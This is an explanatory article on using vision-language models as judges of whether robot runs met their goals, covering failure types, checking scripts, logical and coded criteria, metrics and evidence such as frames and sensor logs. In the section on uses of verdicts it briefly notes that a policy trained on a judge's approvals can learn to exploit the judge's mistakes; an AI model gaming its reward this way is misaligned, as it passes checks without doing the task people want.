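# Checking Whether a Robot's Actions Match Its Intended Goal with Language Models

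## What it means for a robot's actions to match a goal

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language need a way to check whether they carried them out. For a long time, a person watched the robot or an engineer wrote a test for each task. Researchers now increasingly use a language model, usually one that also takes images or video as input (a vision-language model, or VLM). The model, called a judge in this role, receives the goal and an execution trace and returns a verdict. An execution trace is a record of the run, such as a video, an action log, sensor readings or a text summary of these.

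A robot arm at a table with an apple, a pear and a bowl is told to "put the apple in the bowl". The arm is an embodied agent, a system that acts through a physical or simulated body. Its policy is the program that turns camera images into movements. In recent robots, the policy is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Once the arm stops, most benchmarks treat whether it did the right thing as a single question. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks for agents that operate computers or robots and found only three that explicitly assess verification, the step in which an agent judges whether its action had the intended effect. The other benchmarks mostly fold verification into the overall success rate.

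### Four comparisons

A robot told to move an apple makes a plan and carries it out through a series of movements. The physical result is the apple's final position. This allows four comparisons: the instruction with the plan, the plan with the movements, the movements with their physical result, and the result with the instruction. Passing one of these checks is little evidence of passing the others.

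Some robots write out a plan before they move, and the plan itself can fail to match the goal. If the goal is to put the apple in the bowl, the plan "pick up the pear, place it in the bowl" is already wrong. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) sorts bad plans into five types: those that name the wrong object, those that give the wrong place or state for the right object, those with steps in the wrong order, those that lack a step, and those with steps that contradict each other. For example, a plan to open the gripper over the bowl and then grasp the apple cannot work because its steps, though sensible, are in the wrong order.

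A robot can plan correctly and still act wrongly. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a VLA that writes a short text plan before each stretch of movement. In one illustration, the plan is correctly to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. On tasks like those in its training data, the model's plans were always correct, and most of its failures came from actions that did not follow them. A judge that read only the plans would have approved every run, including the failures.

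A robot can also pursue the right goal and fail physically, as when its gripper closes on an apple and the apple slips out. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, measured the stages separately on 50 simulated tasks. With a fine-tuned version of the VLA π0, the gripper came close to the correct object in 84.5% of attempts, grasped it in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. They call the first figure "intention", but it can overstate how often the robot intended to reach the correct object. It counts any moment at which the gripper is within a small radius of that object, so an arm that swept past the apple on its way to the pear would be counted too.

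Finally, the arm may pick up the pear, carry it smoothly and set it down in the bowl. An observer can't recognize this error without knowing that the instruction said apple. By contrast, *I-FailSense* (2025) points out that an observer can often spot a control error without reasoning about the instruction, because the gripper is visibly empty. *InstructMove* (2026) examines 18 episodes in which a later VLA, π0.5, failed to reach the object in the instruction. In most of them, the robot successfully lifted a similar-looking distractor instead.

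The result can also match the instruction even when the robot's plan and actions don't. Suppose the arm is told to put the apple in the bowl but plans to move the pear, then knocks the table, and the apple rolls into the bowl. Someone who only checks whether the apple is in the bowl would call this a success, but someone collecting examples for a robot to imitate would want to discard it.

### Planning failures and execution failures

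Papers usually reduce all this to two kinds of failure. In a planning failure, the robot's intended action was wrong for the goal. In an execution failure, the action was appropriate but did not produce its intended result. Pacaud and colleagues check for each with a separate yes/no question. Their plan check takes the instruction, the proposed plan and an image of the starting scene. Their execution check takes the overall goal, one step of the plan, and images from before and after that step. In practice, a bad plan can be caught earlier, before the robot moves the apple.

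Pacaud and colleagues rightly list "wrong object" as both a planning failure and an execution failure. Taking the pear instead of the apple is a planning failure if the plan names the pear, and an execution failure if the plan names the apple. But many VLAs don't write a plan, so the trace doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) classifies the failures of two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on instructions outside their training set. In 47% and 50% of the failing instructions, respectively, the policy misunderstood the task. For example, "the middle bowl" meant the middle of a row on the table, but the policy took the bowl in the middle of the image. In another 25% and 22%, it went for the wrong object. In 23% and 22% it found the right target but misjudged how far or how hard to move, and in the remaining 5% and 7% it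 finished one step and abandoned the next. The first two categories add up to 72% for both policies, so on these tasks they pursued the wrong target far more often than they made errors in movement. That total is probably more reliable than either part, because one annotator assigned all the labels and the line between the two categories depended on whether the instruction identified the object by position or by name.

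### Older ways of checking

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods for checking robot behaviour. They found that, across these methods, the earlier and more often a verdict is given, and the fewer resources it takes, the less informative a high score is about the task.

Human evaluation is one of the more labour-intensive ways to check a robot's actions. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoEval* that one comparison of the OpenVLA model with its rivals took more than 2,500 runs and over 100 hours of human labour. Most laboratories lack the resources for that and compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, which Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* is too few to separate them with statistical confidence. Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) describe in *ScaleEvals* an automated system that cut active human time per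 100 runs from four hours to five minutes. Some of that saving comes from the VLM that grades the runs, and some from no longer having to reset the scene between attempts.

A hand-written detector takes fewer resources. For the apple, an engineer might write a rule that reports success if the gripper closed on something, moved over the bowl and opened. Such a rule doesn't check whether the apple ended up in the bowl. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies this gap in a simulated testbed, with a success flag based only on the robot's sensing of its own body and a separate record of where the object ended up. Instead of writing rules by hand, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small VLM for each task on about 1,000 example images, which took under ten minutes to collect. This takes little work, but each new task requires repeating it.

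In simulation the object's position is known exactly, so a short script can test whether the apple is inside the bowl. Wan and colleagues explain that this method is limited to simulation because a physics engine reports an object's pose, while a camera system can only estimate it. Researchers often use such a script as the oracle, the reference they take as correct when they grade a judge, but the script can be wrong. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the scripts for 142 tasks in three benchmarks and found 61 defects, of which 40 passed incomplete runs and 21 rejected valid ones. One script, for placing an object on a stand, checked only that the object was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and that the grippers had received the command to open. It passed a run in which the object was still in the gripper, 21 cm in the air. Repairing the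 scripts changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a policy's runs, though no policy changed rank.

A more basic limit of all these scripts and detectors is that somebody has to foresee the task. Sandhu and colleagues' system generates instructions from the objects on the table, and over 2,486 runs it produced tasks with 26 verbs and 32 objects. People are even less predictable. They will ask for the apple, the red fruit, or "the thing next to the pear", and each wording can require a different test.

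### Success as a question to a model

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) loosened this limit in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* by treating success detection as visual question answering. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM, to answer yes or no to a templated question about a short clip, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" A new task then needed only a new sentence in the template. The training labels came from people who watched the recordings.

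The tests compared Flamingo with custom detectors that engineers had built for each setting, using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. In a simulated playroom, the two were close on familiar tasks (83.4% for Flamingo, 80.6% for the custom detector). On tasks absent from training, the custom detector fell to 49.9%, about chance, while Flamingo scored 59.3%. Human raters reached only about 88% on those tasks because they disagreed with one another. With a real arm that inserted and removed gears, the custom detectors were more accurate as long as the camera stayed in the same place. When the view came from the back of the basket, the custom detector for inserting the medium gear dropped from 98.4% to 53.1%, and Flamingo dropped from 94.4% to 89.8%.

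These results are now dated, but the yes/no question format is still in use. Flamingo was near chance in the playroom without the extra training, and even with it reached only 62% on unseen first-person videos of people doing chores. Sandhu and colleagues now put yes/no questions to Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose VLM with no robot-specific training. Its answers matched people's on 90.7% of the questions, though agreement on one laboratory's robots may not carry over to another's.

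### Measuring a judge

Anyone grading a judge needs a reference, either human labels or an oracle. Against that reference, the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the true negative rate is the share of real failures that it labels as failures. (Papers that count a failure as the "positive" case swap the two names.)

Suppose the arm attempts the apple task 100 times and fails 80 times. A judge that always answers "failure" has an accuracy of 80%. It labels all 80 failures correctly, for a true negative rate of 1, and none of the 20 successes, for a true positive rate of 0. The average of these two rates, called the balanced accuracy, is 0.50, no better than random guessing. A second judge examines the attempts and recognises 15 of the 20 successes and 60 of the 80 failures. Its accuracy is lower, at 75%, but its balanced accuracy is 0.75.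 Two purpose-built failure detectors tested by Navasardyan and colleagues behave much like the first judge, answering "failure" almost regardless of the recording.

Balanced accuracy does not show which kind of error a judge makes. A judge that always answers "success" scores 0.50, the same as one that always answers "failure", but their errors have different consequences, so the true positive and true negative rates are worth reporting separately. Agreement bias, the tendency to approve behaviour that did not meet the goal, shows up as a low true negative rate. Balanced accuracy also ignores how common success is. In the invented batch, the judge that scores 0.75 reports 35 successes, but 20 of them are false.

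Some judges return a score instead of a yes or no, such as 0.9 for "almost certainly in the bowl". The usual measure for these judges is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen actual success a higher score than a randomly chosen actual failure. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is again 0.50. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between pass and fail, but whoever deploys the judge still has to choose one.

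AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Scores are calibrated if they match actual success rates, so that about 80% of the attempts scored 0.8 are real successes. A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gave every attempt in the invented batch a score of 0.2, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 20% of them succeeded, but its scores would be useless for telling one attempt from another. If it gave every success 0.52 and every failure 0.51, it would have a perfect AUROC, but its scores would be poor estimates of the probability of success.

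### What a verdict is for

Navasardyan and colleagues list four uses for these verdicts and observe that in all four, systems typically treat the judge's answer as ground truth. The same mistake has different consequences in each use.

When researchers score policies, they combine the verdicts into success rates and use these to compare robots. Errors that favour one policy's style of moving will distort the ranking, though errors spread evenly across policies may not. When researchers filter data, they keep the approved runs as examples for a new policy to imitate, so a false approval adds a run with a dropped apple to the training set, while a false rejection only discards a good run. When the verdict serves as a reward, the policy is trained towards whatever the judge approves and can learn to exploit its mistakes. When the verdict decides whether the robot tries again, a false "failure"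 canie make the arm disturb an apple already in the bowl, and a false "success" makes the robot start its next job with the apple still on the table.

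## Turning an instruction into conditions that can be checked

The instruction "put the apple in the bowl" doesn't specify whether the gripper must let go, whether the apple must stay in the bowl and for how long, or whether the arm may push a pear onto the floor on the way. Unless someone decides these points beforehand, they are left to the judge's interpretation, which may differ each time. The usual remedy is to write down criteria, which are conditions that must hold during or after the run for the goal to count as met.

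Developers write criteria as logical formulas, program code or questions in ordinary language. Formulas and code always give the same result on the same data, but someone has to translate the instruction into them first. Questions need hardly any translation, but they leave most of the interpretation to the judge.

### Goals as logical formulas

A formal goal describes the world through objects, their states and the relations between them. The apple task becomes `inside(apple, bowl)`, which is either true or false at any moment. Temporal logic adds operators for time, so a formula can require conditions to hold always, eventually or in a certain order. "Never touch the pear" becomes `always not touching(gripper, pear)`. A photograph of the finished table can't establish that this condition held throughout the task.

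In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could do this translation. A model received an English instruction and the starting state of a simulated household, and had to return any actions the goal required, in order, and the propositions that should be true at the end. The benchmark's documentation, *Goal Interpretation*, gives the example of cleaning some trays, a bowl and a refrigerator with a rag and then leaving the rag next to the sink. The model has to match each item named in the instruction to a particular numbered object in the simulator before it can write any condition.

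The scoring program counts the outputs it cannot parse and those that name objects or states the simulator doesn't have. It also compares the model's conditions with a reference list. Precision is the share of the model's conditions that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference conditions that the model wrote, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference for the apple task is `inside(apple, bowl)` and `on(bowl, table)`, and the model writes `inside(apple, bowl)` and `holding(gripper, apple)`, all three scores are 0.5.

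The extra condition in that example is an intermediate step that the model wrongly included in the goal. Li and colleagues saw this error among the 18 models they tested. For the task "drinking water", the predicted goal included an open freezer. F1 understates how serious the error is, because a judge that required `holding(gripper, apple)` would reject every run in which the robot let go of the apple. The models also left out conditions that people take for granted. For example, "Put the turkey on the table" should mean putting the turkey on a plate and the plate on the table. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still add conditions that nobody asked for.

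Li and colleagues define a state formula as true of a run if it holds at some moment during the run, so an apple that lands in the bowl and bounces out still satisfies `inside(apple, bowl)`. Their connective "then" requires one formula to hold in an earlier part of the run and another in a later part. The formula `holding(gripper, apple) then inside(apple, bowl)` therefore rules out a run in which the apple rolled into the bowl without the gripper ever holding it, but it still accepts the bounce. To rule out the bounce, the formula would need a condition on the last moment of the run or an "always" operator, which they had not implemented.

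*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) uses temporal logic to express prohibitions instead of goals. A person writes each rule in English. A language model picks out the phrases that refer to things, matches them to a fixed vocabulary of propositions and produces a formula. The person then checks the formula, which requires being able to read temporal logic but is easier than writing the formula, even for experts. Software joins the approved formulas with "and" and converts them into an automaton, a set of states with the permitted moves between them.

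The automaton then follows the robot's plan one action at a time. In one example, a robot in the kitchen has to reach the toilet under two rules. It must enter the living room before the bathroom, and the bedroom before the living room. The planning model first proposes walking to the bathroom. The system blocks this, and a language model explains which rule the action would break. The planner next proposes the living room, which the system also blocks, and then the bedroom. The system allows that move and the rest of the route. Some rules can be broken only at the end of a plan. Under "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it", the fridge may stay open as long as the robot can still close it, and the robot breaks the rule only if it stops with the door open.

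The language model writes the explanations but does not detect the violations, because Yang, Raman and colleagues considered language models too unreliable for that. The guarantee still depends on knowing which propositions are true, which the simulator supplied in their household environment. On a real table, the system would have to determine from a camera image whether the gripper touched the pear.

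### Criteria as code

A script can check the same conditions as a formula, using exact distances, angles and times. Holiday Robotics' *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a framework for creating and scoring simulated factory tasks, uses scripts built from predicates, which are true-or-false tests of the simulator's state at one instant. For example, a predicate can test whether an object is inside a region, upright, at rest or supported by another object.

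To test whether an object is inside a region, the script treats the region as a box and computes how far the object's reference point is inside the nearest face. Suppose the bowl's box extends 6 cm from its centre in each horizontal direction. If the apple's centre is 4 cm off in one direction and well within the other limits, this margin is 2 cm and the apple counts as inside. If it is 7 cm off, the margin is −1 cm and the apple counts as outside. An object is "at rest" if it is moving at less than 2 cm per second and turning at less than 0.1 radians per second.

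A predicate can be true for an instant without the goal being met, as when an apple flying over the table passes through the box. The script therefore counts the consecutive steps at which the predicate is true and resets the count to zero whenever it is false. It records an event once the count reaches the required number, which is 60 for a one-second hold at 60 steps per second.

Holiday Robotics assembles these events into what it calls a job. In that style, the apple task might look like this:

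```
start      apple rests on the table                         0.5 s
required   gripper touches apple, apple is off the table    0.2 s
complete   apple is in the bowl, at rest, gripper is clear  1 s
fail       apple is on the floor                            0.5 s
```

The job counts as complete only if the required event has happened since the start, so an apple that rolls into the bowl after a knock to the table doesn't qualify. The script also fails a robot that drops the apple on the floor, picks it up and then puts it in the bowl. That is the right result only if the person minds that the apple touched the floor.

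Code can test only what the simulator represents. HolidayFactory's simulator has no liquids, so its script for filling a beaker checks that the beaker stood upright under the spout with the valve open for three seconds. For a part that comes out of a press, the script checks that the part's reference point stayed within a 7 cm band above the output table for one second. It doesn't check the part's speed or whether the robot has let go, so it seems to accept a part that the robot is still holding just above the table, much like the defective script Song and colleagues found for placing an object on a stand.

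### Subgoals and questions

If the judge can read English, its criteria can be written in English. *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee, 2025) proposes dividing a task into an ordered list of subgoals and asking a VLM which of them the robot achieved. Its example of transferring water has four subgoals: pick up the cup, align it over the bowl, pour the water and put the cup down. For the apple, the subgoals might be to grasp it, lift it, carry it over the bowl and release it inside.

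The VLM receives the list and the recorded images, and software turns its reply into a vector of ones and zeros. An arm that drops the apple on the way to the bowl gets (1, 1, 0, 0), and an arm that never finds the apple gets (0, 0, 0, 0). The usual success measure takes the smallest entry, so it gives both arms a zero. ElMallah and colleagues cite a pancake-flipping policy that succeeded in only 17% of attempts, although it picked up the spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. Every failure happened while it was moving the pancake to the plate.

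A list of subgoals helps show where a policy fails, but it is a risky definition of success. An arm that pushed the apple up the side of a shallow bowl and over the rim would fail the "grasp" subgoal and therefore the whole task, even though the person got what they asked for. A longer list also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a VLM judged each of four subgoals correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four right about 81% of the time. Its errors probably aren't independent, since a judge that misreads the grasp is likely to misread the later steps too.

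ElMallah and colleagues present a design but report no accuracy figures for it. They acknowledge that someone still has to write the subgoals and success criteria for each new task, and that a VLM may be unreliable when the evidence is off camera or ambiguous. For example, it can be hard to tell from one angle whether the water went into the bowl.

Deng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World*, leave the writing to a model as well. Their benchmark grades AI-generated videos of robots, not recordings of real runs, but the method could be applied to either. For instructions that call for visual reasoning, their prompt asks a multimodal model for three to five yes/no questions about observable events, ordered from what triggers the action to its result. For the apple, such a chain might be:

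1. Does the gripper close around the apple?
2. Does the apple leave the table with the gripper?
3. Does the gripper carry the apple over the bowl?
4. Is the apple in the bowl at the end?

The same model answers the questions from a grid of six frames. The score for this part of the evaluation is five times the share of questions for which the model judges the event completed. A video that passes three of the four apple questions gets 3.75 out of 5, even if it fails the question of whether the apple is in the bowl. That may be reasonable for grading a video, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a robot had finished its task.

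The example chain in their prompt has two problems. The instruction is for the robot to arrange blocks in the order green, red, blue and yellow, from left to right as the robot sees them. The first question is whether the robot picks up the green block first, which the instruction does not require, so a robot that placed the yellow block first would lose marks even if the final row was correct. Another question is whether the green block is on the far left, but it does not repeat that "left" means the robot's left. If the camera faces the robot, a judge could easily mark a correct row as reversed.

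Deng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between their benchmark's ranking of ten video models and a ranking based on human preferences. This correlation is weak evidence about the question chains, because each model's score averages many videos and several other measures. Errors in individual chains could cancel out.

Ordinary language also makes it easy to leave a tolerance vague. *CRAFT* (2025), a system for training teams of robots, uses a VLM to check, from snapshots and position data, whether the robots achieved their current goal. The prompt describes a distance or orientation value below 0.03 as "very close", but adds that this is "NOT a threshold value". The VLM therefore has to judge whether 0.04 is close enough, and it may be less consistent than a script would be.

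### What a generated checklist can omit

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted a checker for each of the 84 tasks in RobotWorld, a simulated benchmark that covers robot arms, legged robots, cars and drones. They group the evidence these checkers use into six overlapping families. Only some apply to any one task, but going through all six for the apple is a quick way to find gaps.

| Evidence | Example in RobotWorld | Possible condition for the apple |
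|---|---|---|
| Position and orientation | The robot stands at the right spot in the kitchen and faces the right way | The apple is inside the bowl, and doesn't just appear to be from the camera's angle |
| Object state | The drawer is closed | The bowl is still upright |
| Contact and motion | The table supports the mug and the gripper has let go | The bowl supports the apple and the gripper has let go |
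| Persistence | A drone's payload stays within all its stability limits for at least the final two seconds | The apple is still in the bowl two seconds later |
| Events and order | The robot releases a piano key before it presses it again | The gripper picked up the apple before the apple reached the bowl |
| Path and safety | The car reverses into its space without crossing the boundary | The arm did not knock the pear off the table |

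The four apple questions cover the apple's position and the order of events, but not whether the gripper let go, so an arm that holds the apple inside the bowl until the video ends would pass all four. They also leave out the pear. A model could add questions about the release and the pear, but it might not generate them, and a limit of five questions leaves little room.

RobotWorld's checkers also avoid the mistake in the block example. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that if the finished stack must be in a certain order, the robot doesn't necessarily have to pick up the blocks in a certain order. Their checkers test physical outcomes and don't compare the robot's actions with a reference sequence, so an unexpected strategy can still pass.

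Conditions that sound alike can also differ in ways that a short question doesn't make clear. Placing exactly three fruits on a plate is a different goal from placing at least three. "Stay balanced for two seconds" might mean any two seconds, so that a robot that wobbles can start the count again, or it might mean one particular two-second window, so that a single wobble during it is a failure.

Hand-built checkers have gaps too. A checker can't detect a relation that nobody included, and it can miss an event that happens between samples.

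### Ambiguous instructions and wrong thresholds

Some errors come from ambiguity in the instruction. Suppose someone tells a robot arm to lift an apple, and it raises the apple 10 cm and then drops it. The run passes if the apple only has to reach 10 cm at some point, but fails if it has to be there at the end. Both are fair readings of the instruction. Which one is right depends on why the person wanted the apple lifted, and a model can't work that out from the word "lift".

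Holiday Robotics measured how this kind of ambiguity affects the criteria that models write. The instruction was to pick up a tote, a type of storage box, from a pallet and place it upright on a running conveyor. This left unclear whether the job was complete when the tote was on the belt or only when it entered the X-ray inlet further along, and how much tilt still counted as "upright". The intended criteria were entry into the inlet and a tilt of at most 10°.

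Four language models each wrote three evaluations directly from the instruction. Holiday Robotics ran these on 15 recordings that the models had not seen, four of successful runs and eleven of failures. Of the 180 verdicts, 21 were wrong. The evaluations by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra accepted every successful run, but 9 of their 99 verdicts on failed runs were also acceptances. The three evaluations by the smaller GPT-6 Luna rejected all 15 recordings, including the four successes. The errors came from ambiguity about when the job was complete and from extra conditions that the models had added.

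In another version of the experiment, the models could first ask a simulated user about anything the task and the scene left undecided, and the user approved their proposals. The evaluations that ran then agreed with the labels on every recording. Asking the user seems worthwhile, but this was one task with 15 recordings, and the simulated user was another language model with a written description of the right answer. Real people may be less sure what they want. This version also added a review step and compiled the evaluation differently, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped.

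The review step caught at least one error that would have been easy to miss. GPT-6 Luna had proposed a single condition that required the tote to be on the belt, upright and inside the inlet at the same moment. That condition ignores a tote that was upright on the belt earlier, and it accepts one that becomes upright only after entering. The simulated user asked for two events in order, with the tote first standing upright on the belt and then entering the inlet. After that change, the evaluation labelled all 15 recordings correctly.

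### Testing the criteria

The most basic test of a set of criteria is whether it works at all in its scene, and Holiday Robotics checks this automatically in three ways. A static check looks for invalid definitions, such as a time limit longer than the run. A reset check runs the physics for four seconds and confirms that objects begin where the job requires them to be. An idle check runs the whole evaluation while the robot does nothing, and rejects the criteria if any job completes. When Holiday Robotics deliberately enlarged the conveyor task's starting region to cover the whole hall, the idle check recorded four jobs as completed even though the robot had not moved.

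These checks can't show whether the criteria match what the person wanted. Holiday Robotics changed the permitted tilt from 10° to 45°, and separately to 1°, and both versions passed all three checks. In the tote experiment, feedback from the checks raised the number of accepted evaluations from 6 of 12 to 12 of 12, yet all 21 wrong verdicts remained. A developer who saw only the acceptance rate would have thought the criteria had improved a great deal.

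To find errors of meaning, someone has to supply cases with known answers. For six of its seven benchmark tasks, Holiday Robotics used three sorts:

- **Region checks** place an object inside and outside each region and confirm that the predicate gives the right answer. There were 185 of these.
- **Start-state probes** move an object to a plausible position from which the job should not start. There were 20.
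- **Scripted trajectories** move objects through a complete run whose correct verdict is fixed in advance. There were 32, with one success for each task and violations for the rest.

A region check would place the apple just inside the bowl's rim and then just outside it. A start-state probe might place the apple in the bowl before the run begins, so the instruction is already satisfied. The scripted runs could include one in which the arm delivers the pear instead, one in which it never lets go of the apple, and one in which the apple bounces out of the bowl.

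The scripted runs exposed a defect that the static and reset checks had missed. The regions that marked the start of a job were 15 to 25 cm tall. When the robot carried an object along a path that dipped back into one of them, the script recorded a second start and counted it as a violation. This caused five false violations in the cart-pushing task and three in the parcel-sorting task. Under the benchmark's rules, a single violation fails a run. Holiday Robotics lowered the regions to within 5 cm of the object's resting height and required the object to stay there for half a second. After that, every test gave the expected result.

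No policy can complete these jobs yet, so the developers have tested their scripts only on failures they thought of themselves. A trained policy will probably fail in other ways. Yang, Li and colleagues test their scoring logic similarly, with positive, negative and borderline cases. They add that placing objects by hand in a successful arrangement can test a predicate but does not prove a robot could reach that arrangement.

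Recordings with known outcomes can test a natural-language question too, but a wrong answer may mean either that the question is bad or that the judge misread the video. One way to tell which is to give a person the same question and recordings. If the person also passes the run in which the arm never lets go of the apple, the question needs rewriting.

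## Turning a robot's run into evidence a model can read

A criterion such as "the gripper has let go of the apple" is useful only if the judge receives relevant evidence. The judge receives only the images, measurements or text that a developer chose to pass on, and each choice leaves some questions about the apple unanswered.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final image | The apple is in the bowl at the end | Whether it was already there at the start |
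| Sampled frames | The gripper carried the apple towards the bowl | A bounce or a touch between two frames |
| Full video | The order and timing of visible events | Anything behind the arm or below the bowl's rim |
| Several camera views | The apple is inside the bowl and not behind it | Contact too slight for any camera to pick up |
| Action log | The robot sent the command to open the gripper | Whether the gripper held anything |
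| Joint and gripper readings | The gripper closed on something and opened later | Whether that object was the apple or the pear |
| Scene graph (objects and their relations as a network) | `inside(apple, bowl)` | Objects and relations that the software doesn't record |
| Force | The gripper is carrying a weight | What the weight is |
| Sound | Something hit the floor | What fell |

### Images and video

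A final image of an apple in a bowl doesn't show whether the robot put it there or it was there from the start. The robot's pose can also mislead a judge. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) used 20 images of a robot arm at a tap. In ten, the arm had opened the tap, and in the other ten it was in almost the same position but had not touched the tap. A VLM judged these images much more accurately when it also received one frame each from the start and the successful end of an expert run.

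Pacaud and colleagues partly solve this problem by giving their judge before-and-after images, which show whether the apple moved but not whether the gripper carried it or the arm knocked it in.

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested an open model of the same name that takes an instruction and ten evenly spaced frames and returns a probability of success. The 459 test runs came from laboratories and robots absent from the model's robot-specific training. RoboJev's AUROC was 0.776 when it received only the final frame from each camera, and 0.890 with the ten-frame protocol. Its base model scored 0.880 with four frames and 0.900 with ten, but the prompt wording also changed, so the extra frames may not explain the whole difference. Going from one frame to several probably matters more than going from four to ten.

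Ten frames can still leave long gaps. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on two sets of recordings that averaged 12 and 54 seconds. Ten evenly spaced frames would be 1.3 seconds apart in the shorter recordings and 6 seconds apart in the longer ones. In 6 seconds, an apple can fall out of the gripper and roll off the table. Passing the whole video may not close the gaps, because the software may also sample frames from it. The ordinary video prompts in the same experiments used one frame per second.

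Software can pick frames from important moments instead of spacing them evenly. In *KITE*, Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub (2026) select up to eight frames with the most movement in the image. This worked better than even spacing in their tests, but they acknowledge that it can miss failures that are very brief or involve little movement. For example, a gripper that never closes on the apple may barely change the picture.

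Dong and colleagues use the robot's own readings to pick frames where the gripper starts or stops opening or closing, or where the arm starts or stops moving. On 50 recordings in which people had marked where one action ended and the next began, this method found 70% of the boundaries to within half a second, compared with 41% when frames were picked by movement in the image.

### Camera angles and cropping

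More frames from the same camera don't help if the arm blocks the view. *ROVER* (2025), a method for reasoning over long robot videos, and the methods compared with it all performed best with a camera on the robot's wrist. They did worse with fixed cameras to the left or right, probably because the object or the gripper was sometimes hidden. But Chen notes that videos from wrist cameras often leave the object or its destination out of shot. A wrist camera might show the apple clearly between the fingers, then swing away before the apple settles in the bowl.

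One camera can show what another misses, but this helps only if the model reconciles the views. In one failure from *World Action Agent* (2026), a VLM controlling an arm judged that both fingers overlapped the sides of a pudding box, although the side view showed the box offset from the fingers. The gripper closed on nothing. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a similar error by a judge that received three views of an attempt to pick up grapes. The judge answered "success" even though the grapes seemed to be in the gripper from only one camera and the other two showed them on the table.

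Navasardyan and colleagues also tried showing the judge less of the scene. A first model receives four frames and the instruction, then draws a rectangle around the region that should show whether the attempt succeeded. This model isn't told the outcome, so its choice of region can't reveal it to the judge. Software crops the fixed-camera images to that rectangle and leaves the wrist-camera images whole. The judge then answers the usual question.

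With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. Out of 2,166 verdicts, it corrected 223 but also made 160 correct ones wrong. The net improvement is unlikely to be chance. The largest gain, from 0.693 to 0.800, came on a simulated set with a wide view and small objects. On contact-rich assembly, the score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

Cropping hurt on four of the fourteen sources:

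- On real bin-to-bin picking, balanced accuracy fell from 0.918 to 0.873. This set has only 13 successes, so a single changed verdict on one of them moves the score by almost four points.
- On before-and-after images of household scenes, it fell from 0.780 to 0.740.
- On one of the two simulated sources, it fell from 0.857 to 0.837.
- On a set of 30 failed kitchen tasks, the judge caught 15 failures instead of 17.

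The household failures involve the wrong object or the wrong place, so a tight crop may remove the other objects or places that a judge needs for comparison. In the apple task, a crop around the bowl would cut out an apple on the floor.

The rectangle also has to be drawn well. When a different model, Gemma-4-31B, judged a set of real-arm runs, it scored 0.842 on the full images and 0.849 with Gemini's rectangles, but only 0.727 with its own. Across all sources, Gemini's rectangles raised Gemma's mean from 0.768 to 0.787. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked nearly as well (0.784), while enlarging the crop to the original image size gave 0.774. The benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather than magnifying the apple.

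### Logs, touch and sound

An action log records what the robot tried to do, which may not be clear from a video. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), the instructions for a failure-diagnosing model explain that it gets both images and code because images alone don't show the intent and code alone doesn't show what happened. Using both can help distinguish a planning failure from an execution failure.

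However, a log is poor evidence of success. In *ProactiveVLA* (2026), a robot explores a scene on its own, and a separate model checks each result from images. The model's prompt forbids a pass solely because a tool reported success, the robot made physical contact, or the arm completed its path. If the robot reports that it turned on a stove but the images show only the gripper against the knob, the model must return "failed" or "uncertain".

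Readings from the joints and gripper are more useful than commands because they record how the robot actually moved. They can also reveal an error before a camera does. In one of Dong and colleagues' recordings, the gripper opened too early, at 13.7 seconds, while the scene still looked normal. The resulting spill wasn't visible until 16.4 seconds.

VLMs aren't built to read long columns of such numbers, so Dong and colleagues convert them into short descriptions, for example of the gripper opening or the wrist turning. They use fixed rules to write these descriptions, which prevents a language model from inventing events at this stage. With both images and descriptions, their system placed the start of a failure to within half a second in 71% of failed runs in the shorter set, compared with 31% without the sensor readings. Without the images, it could still detect that something had changed,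 but it named the right type of failure only 15% of the time, compared with 73% with both.

The readings helped much less with pass-or-fail verdicts, raising accuracy from 98.2% to 99.3%. With the readings alone, accuracy was 90.3%, but the published rates are consistent with a test set of 406 failures and 49 successes, on which always answering "failure" would score 89%. Gripper readings can show when the robot let go of something, but they are almost no help in deciding whether the apple is in the bowl.

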